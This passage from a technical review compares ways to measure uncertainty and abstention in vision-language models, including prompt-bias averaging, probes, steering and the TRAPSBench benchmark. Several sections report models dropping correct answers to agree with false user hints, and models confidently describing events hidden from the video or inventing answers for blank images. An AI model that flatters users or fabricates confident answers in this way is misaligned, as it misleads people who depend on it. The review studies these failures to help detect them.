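In *Detecting Unreliable Responses in Generative Vision-Language Models via Visual Uncertainty*, Avestimehr, Aye and colleagues (2025) use a different test, which they call visual contrast. They compare a model's token probabilities before and after removing the visual evidence relevant to the question. They expect the probabilities to stay similar when an answer is unreliable, because such an answer never depended on that evidence.

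The two methods therefore treat a stable answer in opposite ways. VSE treats "pouch" as more certain if it keeps a probability of 0.9 after mild noise is added to the image, while visual contrast treats it as less reliable if it keeps that probability after the bag is removed. Both can be right, because the evidence is still in the image after mild noise but not after the bag is removed.

Visual contrast could catch some errors that persist under noise. Qwen2-VL called background crops Human as often as face-like regions, so removing the face-like pattern would leave many of its answers unchanged, and visual contrast should mark those answers as unreliable. But with the same wording, most of LLaVA's over-calls did depend on the face-like pattern, so visual contrast would treat them as reliable.

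It can also reject correct answers. A model that would guess "sphere" for any soccer ball is right about an ordinary one, but its probabilities may hardly change when the ball disappears. The method also needs to find the relevant part of the image, and a mistake in doing so could hide the evidence the model used or leave it visible.

Avestimehr and colleagues tested four VLMs on A-OKVQA and report that visual contrast was at least as effective as existing probability-based methods in some comparisons, even when it used only the first token of the answer. Used this way, it takes much less compute than sampling ten full answers. But A-OKVQA is not designed to make the expected answer wrong, so the result does not show how well the method works on images like those in ViLP.

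### Related methods and an independent comparison

Several other methods combine altered images with measures of uncertainty. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering*, compare semantic entropy on original and altered medical images. *HEDGE* (2025) computes this score and two others with the same sampling procedure, and warns that the calibration of scores based on altered inputs can be unstable on images. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, mask the most important regions of an image to address cases where a model's language priors outweigh the visual evidence.

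Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, tested two of these rival methods, but not VSE. They used VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people seeking help with what is in front of them. Using annotators' notes on why people's answers to each question might differ, they selected 150 cases with a poor image, 150 with a vague or invalid question, and 122 where the image and question were each clear but together did not determine an answer. The table shows how well each score separated these cases from clear ones for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

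| Score | Poor image | Vague question | Image and question together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy with VL-Uncertainty's sampler | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| VAUQ | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| VAUQ's entropy without a mask | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| VAUQ with a random mask | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

With the same sampler, blurring images and rewording questions did not improve on semantic entropy. The same was true for Gemini 3.8 Flash, where VL-Uncertainty's AUROC for poor images was 0.51, almost chance. VAUQ did better when it chose which region to mask than when it masked at random, but choosing the region was only 0.01 to 0.02 better than not masking.

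These results don't contradict the gains on A-OKVQA, because Wang and colleagues tested whether a score detects a flawed input, while VSE's developers tested whether it detects a wrong answer. A model can answer correctly from a blurred photograph or incorrectly from a clear picture of a ring-shaped ball. Wang and colleagues also found that some scores may succeed by picking up differences in answer length, which would make them look better at recognizing uncertainty than they are.

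They then altered clear inputs and checked whether a score rose. Semantic entropy can rise even when the input is unchanged, because a second set of samples differs from the first. To measure how often this happens, they compared two halves of the answers sampled from the same clean input. Rises after adding noise are evidence about the image only if they happen more often than this.

Finally, they correlated the change in each score with whether the alteration had turned a right answer into a wrong one, excluding cases where the model abstained on the altered input. The correlations were weak. Alterations often caused errors, but a model's uncertainty did not reliably rise most on the questions where it went wrong.

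## Leading prompts: how they change measured uncertainty

A prompt can favour an answer without providing any evidence about the image. It can do this openly, by telling the model that a particular option is correct, or by accident, for example through the order of the options. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL only the category names and no image, it output the last category listed. Both kinds of cue can change a model's uncertainty score as well as its answer.

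### Accidental cues

In *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, Liu, Wang and He (2025) studied accidental cues. They varied six prompt features that should not affect the answer: the wording of the instructions, the order and labels of the options, and the image's proportions, rotation and noise.

Each question shows a photograph with four descriptions, two true and two false, and asks for the label of one true description. The researchers made 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, VL-Checklist and CREPE, and gave them to GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. The example below is about a photograph of a boat, with the descriptions shortened. The last two are evidently the false ones.

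| Description | Original prompt | Options reordered | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person sitting in a boat with a paddle | first, labelled 0 | third, labelled 2 | first, labelled 2 |
| Person in a shirt and a captain on a boat | second, labelled 1 | first, labelled 0 | second, labelled 0 |
| Boat with a paddle and captain, "in dioxide" | third, labelled 2 | fourth, labelled 3 | third, labelled 3 |
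| "Captain of ground" with a yacht | fourth, labelled 3 | second, labelled 1 | fourth, labelled 1 |

A model that relied only on the picture would give each description the same probability in all three versions. Liu and colleagues estimated the probabilities without the influence of a cue by averaging results across ten versions of the prompt that varied one feature. They call this average "bias-free" for convenience, but acknowledge that some bias may remain.

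"Bias" here differs from the directional bias in the pareidolia study. If a model favours the first option, reordering the options gives that advantage to a different description, so averaging over the orderings largely cancels it. LLaVA would still tend to answer "Human" wherever that option appeared, so averaging would preserve that bias.

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

Liu and colleagues used the answer key to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They first add up the probabilities of the true descriptions to get P(correct). Epistemic entropy treats all the true descriptions as a single outcome:

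epistemic entropy = −P(correct) ln P(correct) − Σ P(i) ln P(i)

where the sum is over the false descriptions. Aleatoric entropy measures how evenly the model divides P(correct) among the true descriptions, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. The total is then

entropy = epistemic entropy + P(correct) × aleatoric entropy

To illustrate the effect of a cue, the researchers use a prompt that gives one description a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. In other versions, the 0.7 moves to a different description, and the average is 0.25 for all four. If the boat question followed this pattern, with the 0.7 on a true description in the original prompt, the results would be:

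| | P(correct) | Epistemic entropy | Aleatoric entropy | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Average over versions | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

The original prompt would underestimate epistemic entropy by 0.40.

This aleatoric term does not measure the ambiguity of an image like the outlet. Both descriptions of the boat are true, and the picture can be clear.

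### Effects at different levels of confidence

Liu and colleagues tested whether cues have more effect when a model is less confident. They defined confidence as P(correct) in the averaged distribution, not the probability of the chosen answer. For each feature, they fitted a straight line relating this confidence to how much the original prompt underestimated entropy. A negative slope means the underestimate grows as confidence falls. These are the slopes for epistemic entropy.

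| Feature varied | GPT-4o: VL-Checklist, CREPE | Qwen2-VL: VL-Checklist, CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | −0.17, −0.10 | −0.02, −0.02 |
| Option order | −0.76, −0.39 | −0.18, −0.10 |
| Labels | −0.38, −0.26 | −0.03, −0.02 |
| Image proportions | −0.15, −0.06 | −0.06, −0.01 |
| Rotation | −0.14, −0.06 | −0.13, −0.08 |
| Noise | −0.12, −0.07 | −0.03, −0.02 |

All 24 slopes are negative, and 20 are statistically significant. For option order on VL-Checklist, as confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the underestimate grows by about 0.38 in GPT-4o but only 0.09 in Qwen2-VL. The study does not report the average underestimate at each confidence level, so we can tell from the slopes how it changes but not how large it is.

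For aleatoric entropy, only five of the 24 slopes are significant, and their signs vary. A smaller test of a Claude model on CREPE, with two of the six features, also gave negative slopes for epistemic entropy (−0.12 for wording and −0.57 for labels). It is unclear which model was tested, because the name in the text is Claude 3.7 Sonnet but the identifier is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The researchers also measured how much entropy changed, regardless of direction. For GPT-4o, both kinds of entropy changed more at low confidence for every feature. According to the abstract, this holds for all the biases they considered, but shuffling the labels changed Qwen2-VL's entropy more at high confidence on both datasets.

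### What the averaging produces by itself

Some of this pattern follows from the mathematics. As with an ensemble, the entropy of the averaged probabilities exceeds the average entropy of the single prompts by the mutual information between prompt and prediction. A typical single prompt will therefore have lower entropy than the average whenever the probabilities vary between prompts, even at random. Liu and colleagues included ten repeats of an identical prompt in another test. Slopes for these repeats would have shown how much of the effect comes from random variation, but the paper does not report them.

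The slopes also have a partly mathematical explanation. If the averaged P(correct) is 0.98 and each false description has 0.01, epistemic entropy is 0.11, so a single prompt can underestimate it by at most that much. If P(correct) is 0.5 and each false description has 0.25, the underestimate can reach 1.04. Aleatoric entropy has no such limit, because a model can divide even a P(correct) of 0.98 evenly between the two true descriptions. This difference alone could make epistemic underestimates depend more on confidence than aleatoric ones do.

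The mathematics weakens the case that low confidence itself makes a model more susceptible to cues. Liu and colleagues wrote in their first version, from June 2025, that lower confidence "leads to" greater underestimation. In the version published in November, they wrote only that the two are associated. The mathematics does not explain why the slopes for option order were four to five times as steep as those for wording in GPT-4o, and the underestimates are still a problem for someone who uses a single prompt.

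The study defines confidence as P(correct), the probability a model gives to the correct answer. If a model gives a false description a probability of 0.97 in every version of the prompt, its P(correct) is at most 0.03, so the study counts it as unconfident, even though its entropy is low with or without averaging over prompts. The low-confidence questions therefore include both uncertain answers and confident errors, and averaging can reveal only the uncertain answers.

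### Why ambiguous images are more exposed

Suppose a model must choose between Human and Cartoon, and a cue adds 2 to the logit of one of them. The table compares an evenly balanced image with a clear one.

| Without the cue | Cue favours Human | Cue favours Cartoon |
|---|---|---|
| Human 0.50, entropy 0.69 | Human 0.88, entropy 0.37 | Human 0.12, entropy 0.37 |
| Human 0.98, entropy 0.10 | Human 0.997, entropy 0.02 | Human 0.87, entropy 0.39 |

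A rule that abstains when entropy exceeds 0.5 would reject the balanced image without the cue but accept it with the cue, and the cue would then determine the answer. It would accept the clear image in every case, and the answer is always Human.

A cue in either direction lowers entropy on the balanced image, but a cue that favours the less likely answer raises entropy on the clear image. The largest underestimates of uncertainty can therefore occur on the images where abstaining matters most. If a system uses the same prompt for every image, the errors it accepts may also be biased in the same direction. Liu and colleagues did not test images with conflicting interpretations, so this remains a prediction for images like the outlet.

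### Averaging over prompts

Liu and colleagues tested whether averaging over prompts improves the AUROC of GPT-4o's entropy for detecting wrong answers. This test is stronger evidence than the slopes because it uses the correctness of the answers and does not assume that the average is unbiased.

| Method | Model calls | VL-Checklist | CREPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1 | 0.749 | 0.587 |
| Same prompt repeated | 10 | 0.741 | 0.608 |
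| Reworded instructions | 10 | 0.778 | 0.644 |
| Reordered options | 10 | 0.784 | 0.630 |
| Shuffled labels | 10 | 0.767 | 0.641 |
| All three text changes | 30 | 0.812 | 0.659 |
| All three image changes | 30 | 0.770 | 0.629 |

Changing the text helped more than repeating the same prompt, so extra sampling does not explain the whole gain. Changing the image helped less, and combining image and text changes did not help further than changing the text alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on altered images had already made the model less sensitive to them. The best score on CREPE is only 0.659.

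*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) criticises VL-Uncertainty for its prompt sensitivity, and for the same reason averaging over wordings may be less suitable for measuring ambiguity. Variation between prompts can still help catch errors, since a model that changes its answer when the options are reordered probably has a weak basis for that answer.

### Prompts that state an answer

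*Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs* (Dang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve open VLMs on questions from nine datasets, then repeated each question with an added sentence such as "The true answer is No". The models changed 65% of their correct answers when the sentence named a wrong option, and corrected 83% of their wrong answers when it named the right one.

The researchers then built a benchmark from questions on which a false hint had misled at least six of the models. Because of this selection, false hints mislead models more often on the benchmark than on ordinary questions, but comparing its difficulty levels still shows that a hint's success depends partly on the question. GPT-4o, which they did not use to select questions, changed 27% of its correct answers on questions that had misled six models, 56% on those that had misled nine and 78% on those that had misled all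 twelve.

Hints also misled models more often on questions where their answers were less stable. Dang and colleagues measured stability by sampling 20 answers to each question and calculating the share that matched the most common answer. This measure does not depend on the answer key, and the result fits the idea that uncertain models are easier to lead. However, the researchers treat a changed answer as a sign of uncertainty in itself, and a model might also change its answer because its training rewarded agreement with the user. *PENDULUM*, a 2025 benchmark for this tendency to agree (sycophancy), gives an example in which two models accept a user's false hint of "two players".

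Warning the models about misleading information or asking them to reason step by step barely helped, and hints still misled them about 70% of the time. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples reduced the rate from about 67% to 7% for direct hints and from about 81% to 33% for indirect ones, such as a remark that blue buses are rare in cities. Calibration error also fell, from 0.47 to 0.23. But on another benchmark, true hints corrected only 16% of the fine-tuned models' wrong answers, so the training may have taught them to disregard hints in general.

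These results do not show whether a model becomes more or less certain when it adopts a false hint. Studies of text-only models address this more directly. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) compares uncertainty estimates with and without an answer suggested by the user, and proposes a method that accounts for the suggestion. In *BrokenMath* (2025), a test of sycophancy in mathematical proofs, two Qwen3 models reported higher confidence when their responses were sycophantic, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 reported lower confidence. A false hint may therefore make an abstention rule less effective with one model and more effective with another.

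### Text that contradicts the image

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, measured uncertainty before introducing a cue. They showed six LLaVA and Qwen-VL models pictures of coloured shapes with text that gave a different colour. To make the image harder, they shrank or partly hid the shape, and to make the text harder, they replaced "blue" with a clue such as the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. They recorded a model's entropy with only the text, H(t), and with only the image, H(v), and calculated

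relative uncertainty = 2(H(t) − H(v)) / (H(t) + H(v))

If H(t) is 0.2 and H(v) is 0.6, relative uncertainty is −1. If a harder image raises H(v) to 1.4, relative uncertainty falls to −1.5. In all six models, the probability of following the text rose as relative uncertainty fell. Contradictory text therefore had more influence when the model was more uncertain about the image relative to the text, consistent with the prediction for ambiguous images. But Zhang and colleagues measured which answer the model chose, not its entropy when given both the image and the text.

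They also tried to separate this effect from a model's own tendency to follow text or images, using the balance point, which is the relative uncertainty at which a model follows each source half the time. The balance point was below zero for the Qwen models, which followed the image even when the text was somewhat easier, and near or above zero for the LLaVA models.

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that models' preference for text or images changed with the dataset, the order of the inputs and the mix of evidence, which suggests that such a leaning is not a fixed property of a model. No single factor it examined reliably predicted the preference. Simple remedies were largely ineffective, and fine-tuning on conflicting evidence helped only partly. A developer who measures a balance point on coloured shapes would therefore need to measure it again on the images and prompts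 the system will receive.

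## Stated confidence, token probabilities and internal signals

A leading prompt can change the uncertainty a developer measures, and so can the choice of what to measure. Suppose a generative VLM receives a dark photograph of noodles and answers "pho". A developer could measure uncertainty about that answer in four ways.

| Signal | How a developer obtains it |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask for a number along with the answer, such as "Confidence: 85", and extract it from the reply |
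| Token probability | Record the probability of each token as the model writes the answer |
| Hidden activations | Record the numbers inside the network at a chosen layer and token, and train a probe to classify them |
| Abstention | Classify the reply as an answer or a refusal |

Researchers can measure stated confidence and abstention from a model's text alone. Token probabilities and activations require deeper access, which companies often don't provide, so Borszukovszki and colleagues measured only stated confidence.

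### Training and testing a probe

A layer's activations for one token form a vector h. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Researchers run the VLM on labelled examples without changing it, record h for each example, and adjust the weights w and the constant b until p predicts the labels. They then test the probe on new examples.

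The labels determine what the probe detects. They can mark whether the model's answer was right or whether the evidence supports any answer, a distinction that *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) draws. The token's position also matters. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) compares one probe that reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, with others that read the last token of the answer.

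A probe with enough weights can score well by memorizing its training examples. To check for this, Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a control task, in which researchers train the same probe on random labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe reaches 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones, its selectivity is 5 points, and most of its success may come from memorization.

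Random labels do not reveal a shortcut in the data, however. TUBench makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, and He and Chen found that a probe given only the image identified the unanswerable ones with over 99% accuracy. Without the question, the probe could not have been detecting whether the table contained the answer. To rule out such shortcuts, researchers need test examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

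### Compressed, blurred and dark photographs

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compares stated confidence with token probabilities in Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, two of the models that Chen and colleagues tested on face-like objects. The models chose the name of a dish from four options. Ferdous tested both models on 100 photographs, clean and with six kinds of degradation (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and low resolution) at three strengths each, which gave 3,800 answers in total.

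The prompt for Qwen2-VL included an example reply with a confidence of 85. Two other prompts produced no usable number in a trial on five photographs. SmolVLM stated a confidence in only one of 15 attempts, so Ferdous measured only its token probabilities, averaged over the answer.

Average stated confidence and average token probability were weak signs of the loss of accuracy in darker photographs. As the photographs got darker, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its average stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its average token probability by 0.06. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and its average token probability from 0.94 to 0.84.

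Within most conditions, though, token probabilities were much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Here are some of the results for Qwen2-VL.

| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong compression | 95% | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Very low resolution | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
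| Moderate low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The result for clean photographs depends on a single error. The AUROC of 0.92 means that this wrong answer had a lower token probability than about 91 of the 99 right ones. Ferdous calculates confidence intervals by resampling the answers, but resampling one error only repeats it, so the interval of 0.86 to 0.97 is too narrow. The four conditions that Ferdous singles out as statistically robust each have one error.

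Strong blur, very low resolution and moderate low light provide better evidence, because each has seven or eight errors and the intervals for the two signals don't overlap. These three conditions are not independent tests, though, since every condition uses the same 100 photographs and the same difficult dishes may cause the errors. For SmolVLM, the AUROC of token probability ranged from 0.54 to 0.96, and several intervals included 0.5, the chance level.

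In severe low light, both signals ranked answers poorly. Averaging over tokens may partly explain the high confidence. Suppose a model divides "takoyaki" into four tokens and gives the first a probability of 0.5. The other three are easy to predict after the first and might each get 0.99. The average is then 0.87, although the probability of the whole name is only 0.49. Ferdous does not report whether the wrong answers favoured a particular dish or position in the list, so these confident errors could be scattered or show a consistent bias.

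### Calibration error hides the difference

In *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), a related study of models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, one model's nearly constant stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.011, compared with 0.053 for its token-based signal. But on the same answers, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.95 for the token-based signal.

Rescaling stated confidence doesn't solve the problem. Ferdous fitted a temperature to Qwen2-VL's stated confidence on clean photographs, and calibration error on those photographs fell from 0.090 to 0.002. But in severe low light, the same temperature raised the error from 0.650 to 0.756.

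*Bigger or Cheaper?* also set a threshold that let each model answer 90% of clean photographs, then applied it to degraded ones. In severe low light, the 2-billion-parameter model still answered 48% of the photographs and got 88% of those right. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 39% and got all of them right. These results are more encouraging than the low-light result in Ferdous, so that failure may not extend to every model and test.

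Token probability is not a good signal on every task either. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) reports that both signals became much worse at ranking answers as tasks grew more complex. The calibration error of GPT-4o's token confidence reached 55% on a set of questions about diagrams. Training can improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence, but *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that this did not link stated confidence more closely to the model's own reasoning. The link was weakest for the visual part of that reasoning.

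### TRAPSBench

The food test always had a correct answer among the options, so it could not show what a model should do when no answer is justified. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, tested this with videos from a physics simulator. Each of their 1,404 pairs has an answerable version and an unanswerable one that differ by one change:

- In 202 pairs, a wall hides the outcome.
- In 500 pairs, the video stops too early. For example, it ends before a ball has settled on either side of a seesaw, and a tiny difference in its path could change where it lands.
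- In 702 pairs, the video stays the same but the question becomes unanswerable, as in "What is the weight of the red color?"

The scoring rule, called PECS, combines accuracy with selective abstention:

PECS = accuracy × max(0, abstention on unanswerable items − abstention on answerable items)

Accuracy here is the share of answerable items that the model gets right. A model that gets 70% of them right and abstains on 40% of the unanswerable items and 5% of the answerable ones scores 0.7 × (0.40 − 0.05), or 0.245. A model that always or never abstains scores zero. Abstaining on an answerable item usually lowers the score twice, because the model also misses a question it might have got right.

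Pramono and colleagues tested 16 VLMs with two prompts. The standard prompt did not mention abstention, while the guided prompt told models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. Each cell below shows the standard result followed by the guided result, averaged over the four kinds of pair.

| Model | Accuracy | Unanswerable items declined | Answerable items declined | PECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
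| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63%, 65% | 49%, 78% | 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.292, 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 72%, 71% | 30%, 86% | 1.5%, 4.9% | 0.197, 0.568 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 70%, 71% | 10%, 57% | 0.6%, 1.4% | 0.064, 0.400 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 70%, 71% | 38%, 66% | 1.4%, 2.8% | 0.246, 0.441 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 54%, 52% | 28%, 39% | 1.1%, 8.9% | 0.142, 0.155 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47%, 46% | 43%, 76% | 2.8%, 25.6% | 0.160, 0.215 |

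Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score with the standard prompt, 0.292. When six of the models failed to abstain, 87% to 99% of their sampled answers described events that were not in the video. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that an object entered at one second, hit a wall and bounced back, although the video hid all of its motion.

Models were typically about four times better at rejecting impossible questions than at noticing missing visual evidence. But some impossible questions, such as one about the weight of a colour, are easy to reject without watching the video. The gap was usually smaller when the altered question asked for a detail that the video could not show.

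### Evidence for an internal signal

Pramono and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen3-VL 8B's activations to separate answerable from unanswerable items. Probes tested on the same kind of pair they were trained on reached a perfect AUROC from the first layer. This shows little, because a wall in the middle of the picture is easy to detect. With random labels, the AUROC was about 0.5, so memorization does not explain the perfect score.

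The researchers therefore trained each probe on one kind of pair and tested it on another. A probe trained on hidden outcomes had an AUROC of 0.76 on videos that stopped early and 0.91 on impossible questions. Hidden-outcome pairs differ only in the video and impossible-question pairs differ only in the question, so a probe that only detected walls should not transfer between them. The AUROC for other combinations was as low as 0.57. Most results changed little when the researchers kept only the unanswerable items that the model had wrongly answered.

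These figures are probably too high, because each comes from whichever of 37 layers scored best on the test data. In every dataset, the two groups have clearly different activations, so even an irrelevant probe could separate them by chance. It would rank the groups correctly at some layers and in reverse at others, and choosing the best layer would select one with the correct ranking. A fairer baseline would be the best score across the 37 layers for probes trained on random labels.

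Pramono and colleagues also changed the activations to see whether the model's replies would change, a method called steering. They subtracted the average activations on answerable items from the average on unanswerable ones, which gave a direction v. While the model wrote its reply, they added a multiple of v to the activations at one layer:

h ← h + αv

With the guided prompt, adding the direction raised Qwen3-VL 8B's abstention on answerable items from 11% to 54%, and subtracting it lowered abstention on unanswerable items from 67% to 32%. With the standard prompt, adding it raised abstention only from 0% to 1%. The researchers conclude that the standard prompt blocks the signal from reaching the output. This block was only partial in Gemma and absent in LLaVA-NeXT-Video, so it is not a general property of VLMs.

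Steering shows that the direction can affect abstention, but the direction might represent a general tendency to hedge rather than missing evidence. The researchers acknowledge this, and say they have not shown that the model's natural refusals depend on the direction. The behaviour of Qwen3-VL 8B, the model they studied most closely, gives little support for an unexpressed signal, since the guided prompt left its PECS on hidden outcomes about the same (0.052 before and 0.047 after).

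### Mismatched X-rays and reports

Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) argue in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* against inferring a hidden answer from an internal signal. They gave four VLMs chest X-rays paired with written reports and asked whether each image supported its report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. Some reports were wrong, describing disease when the X-ray was normal or the reverse.

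None of the models answered "contradicts" for any mismatched pair. Qwen2-VL-7B answered "supports" at least 99% of the time, and InternVL2-8B did so for 79% to 99% of pairs, depending on the kind of mismatch. The result is weaker evidence about the two LLaVA models, because 26% to 79% of their replies did not follow the required format.

A linear probe separated matched from mismatched pairs with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.638 in InternVL2. The similarity score of BiomedCLIP, a CLIP model for medical images and text, reached 0.595. Eldagla and colleagues then tested whether the internal signal was a hidden contradiction:

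- They steered InternVL2 towards its activations on mismatched pairs. At the highest strength, "inconclusive" rose from 8.5% to 16.9%, but "contradicts" stayed at zero.
- They removed the "inconclusive" option. InternVL2 answered "contradicts" for 3.0% of one kind of mismatch and none of the other two, compared with 1.3% of matched pairs.
- They measured how much attention the text positions gave to the image. It was slightly lower on mismatched pairs (AUC 0.438).

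If the model had registered a definite contradiction but the format had suppressed it, steering or a forced choice should have revealed it. The researchers conclude that the mismatch produces only weak uncertainty, and that the text determines the answer because the model attends less to the image.

The probe result may have a simpler explanation. There were 738 matched pairs, 257 normal X-rays with abnormal reports and 481 abnormal X-rays with normal reports. If the matched pairs used the same 738 X-rays, as the totals suggest, the reports were distributed like this:

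| | Normal report | Abnormal report |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 257 | 481 |
| Mismatched pairs | 481 | 257 |

A probe that ignored the X-ray and called every normal report mismatched would be right 65% of the time and have an AUC of 0.652. The probes had AUCs between 0.638 and 0.654 across the four models, so they may have detected only whether the report was normal. The comparison with BiomedCLIP does not rule this out, because BiomedCLIP's similarity score was not trained on these labels. Eldagla and colleagues recommend a text-only test for future work, which would show whether the probes relied on the report alone.

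This would also weaken the steering test, since the direction might mostly represent normal reports. The forced choice does not depend on the probe, so it is better evidence against a hidden contradiction. But the evidence for uncertainty is also weak, because the entropy of InternVL2's output did not distinguish mismatched pairs from matched ones (AUC 0.466, p = 0.24), and the model may simply be poor at reading X-rays.

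### Why a decodable signal may not affect the answer

Activations are all computed from the input, so they can carry information that has no effect on the output. Suppose one activation, a, is 1 when a video hides the outcome and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the logit for "I don't know" minus the logit for "left" is −3 + ka, where k is the weight the rest of the network gives to a.

| k | P("I don't know"), outcome visible | P("I don't know"), outcome hidden | Reply when hidden |
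|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Left |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 | Left |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.73 | I don't know |

A probe that reads the signal *a* would have a perfect AUROC in every row. In the first row, the model does not use the signal. In the second, the signal raises the probability of abstention, but not enough to change the reply. An instruction that added 2.5 to the logit difference would change the second model's reply only when the outcome was hidden, while the first model would still answer "left" whether or not it was hidden.

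Experiments that alter activations can distinguish these cases. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a method by Elazar and colleagues that removes a piece of information and checks whether behaviour changes. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) replaced a VLM's activations with those from another image, which shifted its answer scores in the early and middle layers but less consistently near the end. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) decoded the evidence for the right answer from middle layers, but had to exchange activations in late layers to change the answer.

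Information about an image also differs from information about the model's own errors. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), probes identified which of eight candidates belonged in the solution with an AUC of about 0.7, but probes that predicted whether the model's final answer would be right reached only 0.52 to 0.61.

### An unexpressed signal or a weak one

The TRAPSBench results for larger models resemble the second row of the table. On videos with hidden outcomes, the guided prompt raised abstention in Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning from 22% to 89%, while the model declined only 7% of the answerable videos. It must therefore have been able to tell most of the answerable videos from those with hidden outcomes, a conclusion that doesn't depend on a probe. For the X-rays, forced choice and steering each produced at most a few contradictions, which is consistent with a weak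 or absent signal.

The difference may come from how obvious the problem is. A wall across the scene is easy to see, while spotting a mismatch between an X-ray and a report requires medical knowledge. Blank images are even easier to notice. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replaced images with blank ones for nine open models and measured whether the output probabilities reflected the change. In 28% of 9,000 cases, the probabilities reflected it but the model still invented an answer. In another 48%, the model refused to answer. Invented answers of this kind became more common with size in Qwen2.5-VL, from 26% at 7 billion parameters to 40% at 72 billion, but almost disappeared in the newer Qwen3-VL.

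A developer could use a probe to trigger abstention even if the signal it reads doesn't affect the model's answer. The developer would need to test the probe on the kind of image the system will receive. A probe that detects missing evidence might not respond to the photograph of the outlet, because nothing in it is hidden.

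## Measuring uncertainty, abstention and bias separately

A developer can set an abstention threshold on entropy, stated confidence or a probe's output. To find out whether the threshold also stops errors skewed in one direction, the developer needs one of these scores, a way for the model to abstain, and a count of each wrong answer it gave. The table shows which of these three each case so far supplied.

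| Images | Score | What served as truth | Abstention | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H photographs and FER+ faces | Entropy, disagreement among networks | Votes of many annotators | Confidence threshold | Not reported |
| Birds, hair colour, chest X-rays | Softmax confidence | One label, plus a group | Confidence threshold | Towards the class that usually goes with the cue |
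| Objects that look like faces | Entropy over five categories | One annotator's label | None | Towards Human in CLIP and LLaVA |
| The same objects and face-free controls | None | The same label, and no face in the controls | None, though Other was an option | Towards Human, with or without a face depending on the model |
| Noisy, out-of-scope and galaxy images | "Unknown" replies, caption diversity | One label, or "unknown" | In the reply | Not reported |
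| Images that contradict the expected answer | Semantic entropy, VSE | One correct answer | None, only a ranking of answers | Probably towards the expected answer, but not counted |
| Photographs with four descriptions | Entropy over the options | Two acceptable descriptions | None | Not counted |
| Degraded photographs of food | Stated confidence, token probability | One dish | Threshold, in a related study | Not reported |

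Jones and colleagues came closest to measuring uncertainty, abstention and bias together. Their image tasks had two classes, so any misclassified waterbird was labelled "landbird", and a group's error rate also showed the direction of its errors. But their test images included pictures such as a duck in a forest, which are not ambiguous. On images that people disagree about, Singh and Pakrashi measured uncertainty and applied a threshold, but did not count how often predictions went in each direction. Chen and colleagues counted this but did not let the models abstain. A joint test on ambiguous images would need both an uncertainty threshold and a count of directions, and it would first need a definition of a wrong answer.

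### Truth for an ambiguous image

If 60 of 100 people label the outlet Human and 40 label it Cartoon, an evaluator can keep only the majority label, keep the whole distribution, accept both answers, or treat "unknown" as the right reply. The choice changes which responses count as errors.

| Response | Majority label | Distribution of votes | Both answers acceptable | "Unknown" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
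| Human at 0.99 | Right | Overconfident by 0.39 | Right | Wrong |
| Human at 0.60, Cartoon at 0.40 | Right | Ideal | Right | Wrong |
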